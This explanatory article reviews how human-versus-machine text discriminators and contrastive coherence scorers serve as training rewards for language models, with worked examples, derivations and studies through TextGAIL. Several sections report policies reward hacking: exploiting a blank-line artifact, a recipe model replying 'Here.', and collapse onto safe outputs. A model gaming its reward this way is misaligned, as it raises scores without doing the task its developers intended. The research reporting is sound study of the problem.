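# Human-versus-machine text discriminators as training rewards

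## How a human-versus-machine classifier becomes a reward

A human-versus-machine text discriminator is a model that scores how likely it is that a person, rather than another model, wrote a given text. Most people know these models as detectors of AI writing. Developers can also use the score as a reward when training a language model, to make its writing harder to tell from a person's. The language model learns to write texts that score high, so it picks up whatever the score happens to measure.

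The idea comes from work on generating images. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained two networks against each other. A generator produced samples, and a discriminator estimated the probability that a sample came from the real data. The discriminator was trained to make fewer errors, and the generator to make it commit more. With images, the generator can learn directly from the discriminator's gradient (the direction in which a small change to the picture would raise the score). This doesn't work for text, because a language model picks whole words from a fixed vocabulary and a word can't be changed slightly. de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Training Language GANs from Scratch*, instead used reinforcement learning, which needs only a number for each text, and by analogy they called the discriminator's output a reward.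 Bakhtin, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text*, started from detection. Their classifiers could reliably separate real text from the output of language models, and they reasoned that a score which identifies a model's text could also be used to improve the model.

### The policy, the reward and the KL penalty

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is called the policy. For each prompt, it assigns a probability to every answer it could write. In each round of training, the policy writes some answers, a scorer gives each one a reward, and an update shifts probability towards the answers that scored well. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to predict example answers word by word, whereas reinforcement learning uses only scores for the policy's own answers.

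Two training methods are very common in this field. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Answers that beat the average become more likely and the rest less likely. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs neither this sampling loop nor a separate reward model. It takes pairs of answers in which a judge preferred one and raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the other's, measured against the starting model.

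Most of these methods also penalise the policy for drifting away from the model it started as. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the policy now gives an answer and the probability the starting model gave it, averaged over the answers the policy writes. Training then maximises the average reward minus b times this divergence, where the weight b sets how strongly drift is penalised. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward is accurate and stops it from narrowing to a single high-scoring answer.

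What varies most from project to project is the scorer, and there are roughly three families:

- A contrastive coherence scorer learns to put a real continuation of a text above a mismatched or scrambled one. All its training material can come from people.
- A trained detector or judge learns from texts of two sources side by side, typically human and machine. Some are small classifiers, others large language models with extra training for the task.
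- A likelihood score involves no contrast at all. It is a number computed from the probabilities that some language model gives to the words of the text.

The formula below fits the detector exactly. It also holds for a coherence scorer, with scrambled text in place of the policy's text. A high coherence score therefore means that the text is unlike scrambled text, which a fluent policy may achieve at the start of training. A likelihood score has only half of the formula.

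### What a perfect discriminator computes

Suppose that people answer a certain question with a joke 50% of the time, with something vague 40% of the time and with a full answer 10% of the time. The policy, at the start of training, jokes 10% of the time, is vague 20% of the time and answers fully 70% of the time. (The numbers are invented, and real answers don't come in three kinds, but nothing in the argument depends on that.)

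Suppose a shuffled set contains 100 answers written by people and 100 by a machine. People wrote 50 of the 60 jokes, so the best possible estimate of the probability that a person wrote a given joke is 50/60, or 0.83. They wrote 40 of the 60 vague answers, which gives 0.67, and 10 of the 80 full answers, which gives 0.125.

| Answer | People, h | Policy, p | D = h/(h + p) | Log-odds, log(h/p) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
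| Joke | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.83 | +1.61 |
| Vague | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.67 | +0.69 |
| Full | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.125 | −1.95 |

The general formula is this same counting. Write h for the probability of an answer in the reference distribution (the body of texts that the policy should come to resemble), p for its probability under the policy, and D for the discriminator's output. Training pushes D towards 1 on human texts and towards 0 on the policy's texts, with a logarithmic penalty for mistakes. A given answer therefore contributes h log D + p log(1 − D) to the quantity that the discriminator's training maximises. The derivative of that expression is zero where h/D = p/(1 − D), and solving for D gives

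D = h/(h + p).

This is the first proposition that Goodfellow and colleagues prove. For a perfect discriminator, the odds D/(1 − D) equal h/p because the sum h + p cancels, so the log-odds are log(h/p). Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) write out this step in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* and point out that the log-odds can be read directly from the classifier, as the raw number before the final function squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. The derivation assumes equal amounts of human and machine text in training. With unequal amounts, the log-odds shift by the same constant for every answer.

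Neither expression contains a term for quality. The full answer gets 0.125 only because the policy gives it seven times as often as people do. A wrong or rude answer with the same frequencies would get the same score. A person who asked the question would presumably have liked the full answer best, but a reward built on D trains the policy to stop giving it. Rafailov and colleagues give a good example of why matching people is a strange goal in general. A language model should be aware of a misconception that half the population holds, but nobody wants it to assert the misconception in half of its answers on the subject. A perfect human-versus-machine discriminator would push it towards doing that.

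A likelihood score approximates h alone, to the extent that the scoring model has learned how people write. It ranks the joke first, the vague answer second and the full answer last, as D does here. But it doesn't depend on p, so a policy that already jokes far too much would still get its best score for another joke.

The ratio h/p can also be turned into a reward in several ways. Chirra and colleagues, who work on simulated robots and small video games, list the common choices and the measure of closeness to the expert that each corresponds to. If the reward is the log-odds, the policy's average reward equals minus the KL divergence between its distribution and the human one, so maximising it means matching people. In the example, this average starts at about −1.06 and reaches 0 when the two mixes agree. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues note that if the reward is h/p itself, the expected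 update is identical to ordinary training on human texts, so SFT is related to these methods. They used 2D − 1, which is bounded, and found that bounded rewards keep training stable. Log-odds, by contrast, can grow without limit on a text that people write and the policy almost never does. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use D, which is also bounded and corresponds to another divergence.

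### Freezing the discriminator or retraining it

If GRPO uses D as the reward with no KL penalty, and a group of ten answers matches the starting proportions of one joke, two vague answers and seven full ones, the average reward is 0.30. GRPO subtracts this average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the joke an advantage of about +1.9, each vague answer +1.3 and each full answer −0.65. The update therefore makes jokes and vague answers more common and full answers rarer.

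The outcome depends on whether the discriminator also changes during training. Developers train a frozen discriminator once and then leave it alone, so its scores stay at 0.83, 0.67 and 0.125 whatever the policy does. Training reinforces vague answers at first, but the group average rises as jokes become more common. Once the average passes 0.67, vague answers score below it, and the policy eventually jokes 100% of the time.

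Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that maximising reward alone leads to diversity collapse, the narrowing of a policy's outputs to a few patterns. Average reward is highest when all probability is on the highest-scoring text. They stress that the collapse would happen even with a reward that captured human preferences perfectly and with perfect exploration of the possible texts. It is therefore the default outcome here and doesn't indicate a bug. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same explanation for the collapse.

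A person might write any one of those jokes, but no group of people would joke every time. In this example, humanlikeness (how hard a text is to tell from human writing) therefore depends on the mix of answers as well as on each answer, and a fixed score for each answer can't reflect a change in the mix. The score of 0.83 was correct for the policy that existed when the discriminator was trained, but it is badly out of date for the policy that training produced.

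Retraining the discriminator fixes this. With the policy at 100% jokes, a fresh discriminator gives the joke 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or 0.33, and gives 1 to anything that people write and the policy doesn't. A fully collapsed policy could not learn from those higher rewards, because it never samples the other answers. But if it still gives each of the others 1% of the time, the joke scores 0.34, the vague answer 0.98 and the full answer 0.91, and the policy moves back towards the human mix. A co-trained discriminator, which its developers retrain on the policy's latest outputs throughout training, applies this correction continually. The pressure disappears only when p equals h everywhere, because D is then 1/2 for every text and every answer in a GRPO group earns the same reward.

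The policy then gives a full answer 10% of the time, down from 70% before training, and the training has fully succeeded as measured by the reward.

Co-training has its own difficulties, mostly with timing. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that if the generator trains for long without an update to the discriminator, it collapses onto a few outputs, which they called "the Helvetica scenario". *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a related problem in language models, where one discriminator update per policy update leaves the discriminator under-trained and its reward noisy and easy to exploit. Its remedies are to run several discriminator updates per policy update, keep older texts in the discriminator's training data, and cap extreme rewards. Ordinary reward models can also become outdated. *DeepSeekMath* tried a version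 of GRPO that keeps retraining the reward model on the policy's new answers, with 10% of older data mixed in. This improved results on mathematics problems, mainly in the first round. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) directly compares a frozen text discriminator with a retrained one.

### What the KL penalty changes

The other defence against collapse is the KL penalty, and here too the end point has an exact formula. Let p0 be the starting policy and r the reward. The quantity to maximise is the average of r − b log(p/p0). Up to a constant, this equals −b times the KL divergence between p and the distribution proportional to p0 · exp(r/b). A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree, so the best policy is that distribution:

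p ∝ p0 · exp(r/b).

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating. The starting policy is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and b sets how much the evidence counts.

Now let r be the log-odds of a frozen discriminator that learned to separate people from the starting policy, so that r = log(h/p0). Then exp(r/b) is (h/p0)^(1/b), and the optimum becomes

p ∝ p0^(1 − 1/b) · h^(1/b).

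When the penalty weight b is 1, the starting policy p0 drops out and the result is h, the human mix. Without the penalty, the same frozen discriminator led only to jokes. A larger b leaves the policy between p0 and h, while a smaller b carries it past h, because the exponent on p0 turns negative and the policy is rewarded for avoiding what it used to write.

| KL weight b | Joke | Vague | Full |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
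| Starting policy | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| 2 | 29% | 37% | 34% |
| 1 (human mix) | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 24% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 0.02% | almost never |

So at b = 0.5 the policy jokes three times out of four, where people joke half the time, and it almost never gives full answers. It exaggerates the features that distinguish human writing, much as a bad parody exaggerates a writer's style. The result also depends on the form of the reward. With D itself in place of the log-odds, b = 1 gives 16%, 28% and 56%, because D only ranges from 0 to 1 and so changes the policy less.

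The case b = 1 predates the use of discriminators with today's reinforcement methods. In *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation*, Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020) proved that multiplying a language model's probabilities by the exponential of an ideal classifier's log-odds gives the distribution of the human data. Without retraining the language model, they drew many candidate continuations from it and picked among them with odds proportional to h/p. In the example, weighting ten jokes, twenty vague answers and seventy full ones by 5, 2 and 1/7 yields 50, 40 and 10. On real text, where they generated 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) after a prefix of 120, human raters significantly preferred the reweighted output to that of the plain language model. In this case, text closer to human writing was also better, which is unsurprising when the task is to continue a book or a news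 story and the language model writes worse than people do.

DPO uses the same formula, solved for the reward. Rafailov and colleagues find that any policy p is optimal for the reward b log(p/p0), plus a constant for each prompt. At b = 1, the reward that makes the human distribution h optimal is therefore log(h/p0), which is again the discriminator's log-odds.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL-penalised optimum gives every answer a probability above zero, provided the starting policy did, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse. This is mathematically correct but guarantees very little in practice, since at b = 0.1 the full answer in the example keeps a probability of only about 3 in a quadrillion. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies a practical problem in a setting where an answer is either valid or not. The network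 may be unable to represent the ideal distribution, and with a small b the optimiser then tends to move towards policies that repeat a handful of valid answers. A large b has a drawback too. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that, in planning tasks, diversity keeps falling without the penalty, and that the penalty preserves some of it but lowers accuracy on the training problems.

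The numbers in the table are also idealised because, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out, GRPO and its relatives only approximate the objective behind the formula. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group, so multiplying every reward by ten would change nothing, whereas in the formula it would be the same as dividing b by ten. A weight such as the 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* therefore can't be looked up in the table. A weak penalty with a frozen discriminator probably still leads to overshoot.

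Retraining can be combined with the penalty. The reward is then log(h/p) for the current p, and by the same algebra the resting point is p0^(b/(1+b)) · h^(1/(1+b)), normalised. For any positive b, this lies between the starting policy and the human mix, so there is no overshoot. At b = 0.5, it is 36% jokes, 40% vague answers and 24% full ones.

This holds only if the discriminator keeps up with the policy. Suppose the developers let the policy settle at 75%, 24% and 0.4%, retrain the discriminator, and let the policy settle again. Full answers have become so rare that the new discriminator treats them as strong evidence of a person, so the policy shifts to giving full answers 99.8% of the time. The next round shifts it back. The training never converges, even though each discriminator is perfect for the policy it was trained on.

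### Humanlike but unhelpful, or not even humanlike

Two quite different things can go wrong with such a reward, and they call for different repairs.

One problem is that humanlikeness can be the wrong goal even when the discriminator is right. Suppose D equals h/(h + p) exactly, with constant retraining and no KL penalty. The policy ends at 50%, 40% and 10%, and no classifier can do better than chance. But someone who wants an answer now gets a full one only 10% of the time, down from 70% before training. The policy became more humanlike without exploiting any flaw in the discriminator, yet it became less helpful, meaning that its texts serve the people who asked for them less well. A more accurate discriminator would lead to the same result more reliably.

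Adding a second reward for what people actually want does help, and so does changing who wrote the human half of the training data. If the reference texts came from experts who joke 5% of the time, are vague 5% of the time and answer fully 90% of the time, the starting policy's joke would score 0.33, its vague answer 0.20 and its full answer 0.56. The same formula would then give full answers the highest reward.

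The other failure is that the discriminator is wrong and the policy exploits its errors. Suppose the human answers came from a website whose software leaves a blank line at the end of every post, and the policy's answers have no such line. A classifier can detect a blank line far more easily than a sense of humour, so it may rely on the line. The policy can then sharply raise its reward by adding a blank line to otherwise unchanged answers, though no reader would find the text any more human. This is reward hacking, which means raising the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. Damani and colleagues warn that discriminators that work on raw text can latch onto wordiness, vocabulary or formatting, so they show the discriminator only selected features of each text. Deng and colleagues mention that an earlier classifier of human and model text was not robust to random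 changes in its input. Korbak and colleagues note more generally that any learned reward is a stand-in, with weak spots that a policy can find.

Retraining the discriminator and applying the KL penalty both help against errors of this kind. Once the policy's answers also end in blank lines, a retrained discriminator can no longer use that feature to identify human text and must rely on others. The penalty discourages the policy from producing unusual texts on which nobody has checked the discriminator's scores. Neither measure fixes the problem of the wrong goal, although a heavy penalty keeps the policy closer to its original 70% of full answers by limiting imitation overall.

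The reward rises both when the policy hacks the reward and when it faithfully imitates unhelpful people, so the reward curve doesn't show which failure has occurred. A newly trained discriminator or a human reader can still easily pick out the policy's texts after reward hacking, but not after faithful imitation. Detecting the unhelpfulness requires measuring whether the texts answer the question.

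## Coherence scorers trained on scrambled human text

In 2018, language models wrote acceptable sentences but became incoherent within a paragraph. Researchers wanted to reward coherence but had no formula for it, so they turned to contrastive coherence scorers.

Cho, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Towards Coherent and Cohesive Long-form Text Generation* (2018), using about 60,000 reviews from TripAdvisor and 220,000 from Yelp, each at least ten sentences long. Their policy, a recurrent network (the usual design before transformers), read the first five sentences of a review and wrote the next five.

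### How the two discriminators work

Cho and colleagues built one discriminator for coherence (whether all the sentences make sense together) and another for cohesion (whether each sentence fits the one before it).

The coherence discriminator takes the opening five sentences, S, and a candidate continuation, T. It represents each sentence by the average of its word vectors (lists of numbers that represent word meanings), which discards word order. Its two networks form a dual encoder. One condenses the sentences of S into a single vector, and the other, with the same design but its own parameters, does the same for T. The score D(S, T) is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors and ranges from −1 to 1.

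The cohesion discriminator works the same way on two neighbouring sentences, except that it keeps the word order. After a sentence about staff greeting the guests, "They explain everything to you" follows naturally and "You explain everything to them" doesn't, though the words are nearly the same.

Both discriminators need bad examples, or negatives. For every real pair in a training batch of B pairs, the researchers made 2B − 1 bad ones:

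- B − 1 pairs join the opening to the continuation of some other review in the batch.
- One pair keeps the right continuation but shuffles its sentences.
- B − 1 pairs use another review's continuation and shuffle that too.

For cohesion they shuffled words instead of sentences. Training then minimises a ranking loss:

loss = max(0, 0.2 − D(S, T) + A),

where A is a weighted average of the negatives' scores. The loss reaches zero once the real continuation beats that average by 0.2. A negative with score x gets a weight proportional to exp(2x), so the most convincing negatives count most.

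A ranking loss only compares scores, so a score of 0.3 means little by itself. The reward for a continuation the policy wrote is therefore its score minus the mean score of the negatives for the same opening. The mean doesn't depend on what the policy wrote, so subtracting it doesn't change which of two continuations of the same opening gets the higher reward. It serves as a baseline that makes training less noisy, much like the group average in GRPO. Cho and colleagues weighted the two rewards equally and kept both discriminators frozen. They also continued supervised training alongside the reinforcement learning to keep the policy's text grammatical.

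### How well it worked

The researchers tested the discriminators by having them pick the true continuation from 100 candidates. The better coherence discriminator ranked it first 26% of the time on TripAdvisor and 39% on Yelp, compared with about 1% by chance. The cohesion discriminators did so only 11% to 14% of the time, perhaps because many different sentences can follow any given sentence in a hotel review.

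Training on the rewards brought the policy's text closer to the real continuations. On TripAdvisor, BLEU-4, which measures overlap in short runs of words, rose from 0.19 to 0.24, and diversity hardly changed. The researchers asked crowdworkers to compare texts for 200 TripAdvisor reviews. They removed as probable spammers any judges who preferred the trained model's text to the human text more than 40% of the time. Their appendix gives the figures from before the removal. Each cell below gives the trained model's share first, and the remaining judgements were neutral.

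| Comparison | After removing judges | All judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coherence, against the baseline | 37.2% v 31.8% | 39.3% v 37.6% |
| Coherence, against human text | 29.0% v 39.7% | 35.6% v 42.9% |
| Cohesion, against the baseline | 36.4% v 30.5% | 36.3% v 37.1% |
| Cohesion, against human text | 29.9% v 39.2% | 34.3% v 42.1% |

The filter selects judges by their answers to one of the questions under study, so it is bound to make the human text look better. It increases the human text's lead on coherence from 7 points to 11. It also increases the trained model's lead over its own baseline on coherence from under 2 points to more than 5, and turns the model's small deficit on cohesion into a clear lead.

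This could be legitimate, because careless judges add noise that hides real differences, but the rule detects carelessness poorly. The judges used a five-point scale, so someone clicking at random would favour the model 40% of the time on average. Roughly half of such people would pass the filter, while an honest judge who liked the machine's reviews would be excluded. The improvement over the baseline was probably real but small, and the evidence for it depends heavily on the filter.

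### What mismatched text teaches a scorer

An example from Cho and colleagues suggests that the coherence discriminator learned to match the mood of the two texts. The opening complains about an overpriced hotel with a shared bathroom. The real continuation complains about the beds, the breakfast and the staff, and earns a reward of +0.37. A continuation from another review praises the nearby restaurants and clean rooms, and earns −0.20. Readers would agree with this ranking, but the discriminator could produce it from mood alone, without following either text.

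The formula for a perfect discriminator explains why. For a classifier that learns to tell true pairs from random re-pairings, the odds h/p become

P(T given S) / P(T),

the probability of the continuation after this opening divided by its probability after any opening. Suppose that a certain complaint about breakfast follows 6% of angry openings and 2% of all openings. Its ratio is 3. Now suppose that a garbled version of the complaint is a thousand times rarer in both settings. Its ratio is still 3. Bad grammar and false claims cancel out whenever they are equally rare above and below the line. (A ranking loss doesn't produce exactly this ratio, but the same logic applies.)

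Shuffling is meant to make the classifier somewhat sensitive to structure. But only one of the 2B − 1 negatives (one of 63 in a batch of 32, for example) has the right content in the wrong order, and the classifier can reject all the others by topic or mood. Even if the shuffled text scores 0.5 higher than each of the others, it gets only about 4% of the total weight.

The policy's output fits this account. Given an opening that praised a hotel, the plain model kept returning to the breakfast. The trained model stayed positive throughout and covered more topics, but it also described a marina with its own small swimming pool and gym.

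Sun, Yang and Yousefzadeh (2020), in *Improving Language Generation with Sentence Coherence Objective*, provide a more extreme case. They trained a classifier to judge whether two sentences came from the same paragraph, using random sentences as negatives. It was right 94% of the time, while a person who tried 50 pairs got 92%. They then used its raw score as a reward for GPT-2, an early transformer language model. Given a prompt about severe breathing problems, the trained model produced a long paragraph that rarely strays from illness and injury but is nonsense throughout, including a claim that salt is a source of antibiotics. Sun and colleagues considered the trained model's output significantly more consistent than plain GPT-2's, but conceded that its wording and grammar were sometimes less natural.

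High accuracy on scrambled text is weak evidence that a scorer will handle machine text well. *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?* (2021) reports 97.8% accuracy at telling newspaper articles from copies with shuffled sentences. But *Rethinking Coherence Modeling* (2020) found that models trained on this kind of task generalised poorly to machine translations and summaries, which contain other kinds of errors, and concluded that the training method was unsuitable for them. A later survey, *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025), still lists the same problem.

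### The same scorer with different negatives

Krishna, Chang and colleagues (2022) provide the cleanest evidence on negatives in *RankGen*. They trained versions of one 1.2-billion-parameter scorer to match an opening from a book to its true continuation, and varied only the negatives, or wrong answers. One version used passages from elsewhere in the same book, another used continuations written by a language model, and a third used both. The table shows how often each version preferred the true continuation, where guessing would give 50%.

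| Negatives in training | Against a misplaced passage, books / Wikipedia | Against machine text, books / Wikipedia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misplaced human passages | 99.1% / 92.7% | 69.8% / 59.7% |
| Machine continuations | 80.2% / 68.3% | 94.7% / 89.2% |
| Both | 99.1% / 92.3% | 92.0% / 74.9% |

The scorer trained only on misplaced human passages did better than people at spotting a misplaced passage (people got 94.5% and 91.0%), but it was not much better than chance at telling a person's continuation of a Wikipedia article from a machine's. Its training had included no examples of machine mistakes. The version trained only on machine text often accepted fluent human prose that was out of place.

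However, when Krishna and colleagues used the scorers to choose the best of 20 samples from a language model, the version trained with misplaced passages did slightly better than the version trained with machine negatives. On a measure of how closely the chosen texts, taken together, resembled human text, the two versions scored 81.4 and 80.2, compared with 77.3 for plain sampling. Leaving machine errors out of the training data therefore did no visible harm when the scorer only had to choose among a few reasonable candidates. But they didn't train a policy on these scores, and reinforcement learning searches much harder for high-scoring texts than choosing among 20 samples does.

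Machine negatives can also be too easy. In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) first tried to train a reward model for fiction by contrasting human stories directly with machine stories. Training converged quickly but produced a poor model, which they attributed to the large gap in quality and to surface differences. So they made subtler negatives. For about 30,000 pairs, a language model rewrote a human story with a limited flaw, such as an altered ending. For another 10,000, language models wrote both texts, but the one that wrote the better text had access to the human author's continuation. Trained on these and other pairs, some of them based on readership figures from a literary website, the scorer picked the preferred story out of four 75.0% of the time, against 66.3% for the best existing model. They tested it only for choosing among finished stories, not as a training reward.

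Adversarial methods avoid the choice by using the policy's latest outputs as negatives. Only one of the scorers in the rest of this section does this.

### Rewarding the order of sentences

Mismatched text mostly teaches topic, so one might use order alone. Bosselut, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2018), in *Discourse-Aware Neural Rewards for Coherent Text Generation*, tried this on cooking recipes, where order obviously matters. They trained a network, which they called a teacher, to give a recipe and the same recipe in reverse the most dissimilar vectors possible. The teacher then stayed frozen. The policy wrote a recipe from a title and a list of ingredients, and its reward was

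similarity to the real recipe − similarity to the real recipe in reverse.

This reward needs a real recipe for every prompt, which the hotel-review discriminators didn't. One version of the teacher scored whole recipes, and another scored windows of three to six sentences and gave each sentence its own reward. Only the windowed version beat plain supervised training on word overlap with the real recipe, with a BLEU-4 of 4.88 against 4.74. The whole-recipe version got 4.25. (These figures are on a scale of 0 to 100.)

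The policy also learned to exploit the teacher. When Bosselut and colleagues trained on the reward alone, the model answered a request for chili grits with the one-word recipe "Here." The teacher had been trained on real recipes in two orders, which did not teach it to penalize one-word recipes. They kept the recipes readable by mixing in the supervised objective with a weight of 3%, against 97% for the reward.

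Human judges compared the outputs on 100 recipes. The tested model combined the windowed ordering reward with a word-overlap reward, and judges preferred its order of actions to the supervised model's by 45% to 38%. Against a model trained with the word-overlap reward alone, they were almost evenly split, at 40% to 41%. On recipes longer than 100 words, the tested model led by one percentage point. So judges didn't see a clear gain in ordering from the ordering reward, although it helped somewhat with the use of ingredients.

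Bosselut and colleagues also acknowledge that their teachers encourage common sequences of steps, even when a particular dish needs a different one. Cho and colleagues add that reversal is only one of many ways to get an order wrong. Five sentences have 120 possible orders, and a policy is unlikely to write the sentences in exactly reverse order.

### A story critic as a reward

Coherence is a narrow goal for fiction. In *Cut the CARP*, Matiana, Smith and colleagues (2021) applied the same contrastive training to readers' comments on stories. Their model, CARP, has one encoder for passages and another for critiques. They trained it on about 1.3 million passage-comment pairs, using comments on other passages in the batch as negatives.

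Critics often quote the line they are discussing, so a model could match a comment to its passage through the quotation alone. To remove such shortcuts, the researchers masked every shared run of four or more words and replaced names with generic ones. They also asked 200 people which of nine comments, such as "This kind of drags on", suited each of seven short stories. CARP's choices matched people's better than GPT-J's did, although GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, is over eight times the size of the largest CARP.

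CARP is a flexible scorer because the user can write the criterion in plain words. But it measures whether a comment suits a passage, and a comment about vivid imagery can suit a badly written passage.

Castricato, Havrilla and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Preference Learning for Storytelling via Contrastive Reinforcement Learning*, used CARP to train a 750-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The reward was the similarity between a generated story and a criterion, with a KL penalty. For some criteria the policy exploited the reward and collapsed, and for others it learned nothing. The researchers attributed both failures to CARP's scores, which cluster in the middle of the range and so barely separate one continuation from another.

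To fix this, they replaced free-form criteria with a few fixed categories. They grouped the critiques into 91 clusters and picked six topics that lay far apart, such as family, fighting and imagery. They then retrained part of CARP as a classifier on about 1,000 examples of each topic. In a separate test, the categories were good, neutral and evil characters. Twenty-five participants then read story segments and guessed the intended category.

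| System | Correct topic | Correct character type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 trained with the revised CARP | 61.5% | 67.5% |
| GPT-2 trained with the original CARP | 53.3% | 50.6% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B, prompted | 48.9% | 46.0% |

The small model beat one more than 20 times its size. Castricato and colleagues describe this as a human preference for its stories, but the task was to identify a category, not to choose the better story. One of their samples for imagery describes a tentacled creature in dense, lurid prose that includes an invented word. It makes little sense, but a reader would easily identify it as imagery. They also say the results are something of an upper bound, since they chose the six topics for being easy to separate.

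### Adding a co-trained discriminator, in music

*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025), the most recent test of such rewards, trains a model to accompany a live melody with chords. The model must choose each chord before it hears the note the chord will go with. The results bear on text only by analogy, because music has no facts to get wrong and a chord vocabulary is far simpler than a language. But the coherence rewards are built almost exactly like those for hotel reviews, and unlike the text studies, the experiment compares the same training with and without an adversarial discriminator.

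The coherence reward averages two types of scorer. One is a dual encoder that learned to match each melody to its own chords among all those in the batch. The other is a classifier that learned to tell true melody-chord pairs from random re-pairings. All the negatives are therefore mismatched pairs of real music, and neither scorer trained on the policy's output.

A policy trained on these scorers came to rely on a few safe chords, even though the training already included a penalty for playing one chord more than four times in a row, a bonus for randomness and a KL penalty with a very small weight (0.001). That makes sense when the policy has to choose chords without knowing the next note, because a chord that goes with most notes is always a safe choice.

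Wu and colleagues then added a discriminator that learned throughout training to tell the policy's chords from those in real songs. It receives only the chords, so it can't judge whether they fit the melody, but it can recognise a progression that no songwriter would use. In the table, harmony is the share of the time that the melody note belongs to the chord, and diversity is roughly the number of distinct patterns in the output.

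| System | Harmony | Diversity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised training only | 0.368 | 29.5 |
| Coherence rewards | 0.476 | 20.8 |
| Coherence rewards and co-trained discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 |
| Real songs | 0.727 | 27.9 |

The discriminator recovered most of the lost diversity without reducing harmony. Diversity averaged 25.5 with it and 20.9 without it over three training runs, a difference several times the spread between runs. The gain in harmony is less certain. The diversity measure also uses the chord encoder from one of the reward models, so it isn't independent.

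Twelve experienced musicians also played with the system. They rated it higher than an earlier one trained on coherence rewards for how fast it adapted and how much control they felt they had. One complained that the earlier system "just keeps giving me the same two chords". That system differed in other ways, including its training data, so the ratings don't isolate the discriminator's effect.

The work on inverse reinforcement learning advised updating the discriminator several times for each policy update. Wu and colleagues did nearly the reverse, because they were more worried about a discriminator so strong that the policy could never raise its reward. They updated the discriminator once for every five policy updates at the start, and after that only when the policy was already doing well against it, which came to 67 updates over 1,000 policy updates. The right balance presumably depends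 on which of the two learns faster in a given setting.

Doubling the discriminator's weight lowered harmony to 0.456 and did not improve diversity. When the researchers removed the rule-based penalties, including the one for invalid output, the policy learned to produce sequences that weren't valid chords, even with the co-trained discriminator still in place.

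## Adversarial imitation of human writing with TextGAIL

Most of the coherence scorers were not trained on the policy's output. Other researchers meanwhile applied Goodfellow and colleagues' method to text, training a discriminator alongside the generator. For several years, these text GANs (generative adversarial networks) did no better than plain supervised training, and often worse. Wu, Li and Yu (2021) got better results in *TextGAIL* by starting from pretrained models, and also tested what their discriminator had learned.

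### Why early text GANs were unstable

Text GANs were meant to fix a mismatch in supervised training. A supervised model learns to continue human text, but when it generates text it has to continue its own, so one odd word can lead to more. A GAN's generator trains on its own text throughout.

*SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2016) used reinforcement learning to get around the missing gradient, with the discriminator's output D for a finished text as the reward. Because unfinished texts have no score, SeqGAN estimated the value of a word in the middle by completing the text several times from that point and averaging the scores.

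This kind of training is noisy because the policy learns only from the texts it happens to sample, and the reward keeps changing as the discriminator learns. Yu and colleagues found that too many generator updates between discriminator updates made the reward misleading, a common problem when the two are trained together. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues point out that the opposite can happen early in training, when the discriminator easily rejects every sentence and the generator has nothing to learn from.

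Early results still looked good. When 70 experts on Chinese poetry judged a mix of poems, they took 54% of SeqGAN's for human work, compared with 42% for a supervised model and 60% for real poems. But *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) showed that much of the apparent progress came from ignoring diversity. Lowering a language model's temperature makes it stick to likely words, so its sentences get better but more alike. One popular benchmark scored sentences by how improbable they were under a known source, so lower was better. SeqGAN scored 8.74 and a supervised model 9.40, but the same supervised model scored 5.50 at a temperature of 0.4. Because the benchmark didn't measure diversity, a model that only repeated one likely sentence would also have scored very well. When Caccia and colleagues compared both quality and diversity across a range of temperatures,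 supervised models beat the GANs throughout. They also found that most of the published GAN code was prone to extreme diversity collapse.

Most text GANs began with supervised training and added only a little adversarial training. ScratchGAN, a system by de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, skipped the supervised phase. It gave a reward after every word, used very large batches to average out the noise, and regularised the discriminator to stop it memorising the training data. The large batches helped most. None of 50 runs with different random seeds collapsed. On several measures of quality and diversity, ScratchGAN was about as good as a supervised model. Its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, was much worse (154 against 42), though supervised training directly optimises that measure. ScratchGAN therefore fixed the instability but showed no clear advantage over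 supervised training, which is simpler.

### How TextGAIL works

Wu, Li and Yu suspected that earlier discriminators had given poor guidance. They took TextGAIL's name and basic idea from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a method for learning control tasks from demonstrations. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models adversarially, lists this kind of work among its forerunners.

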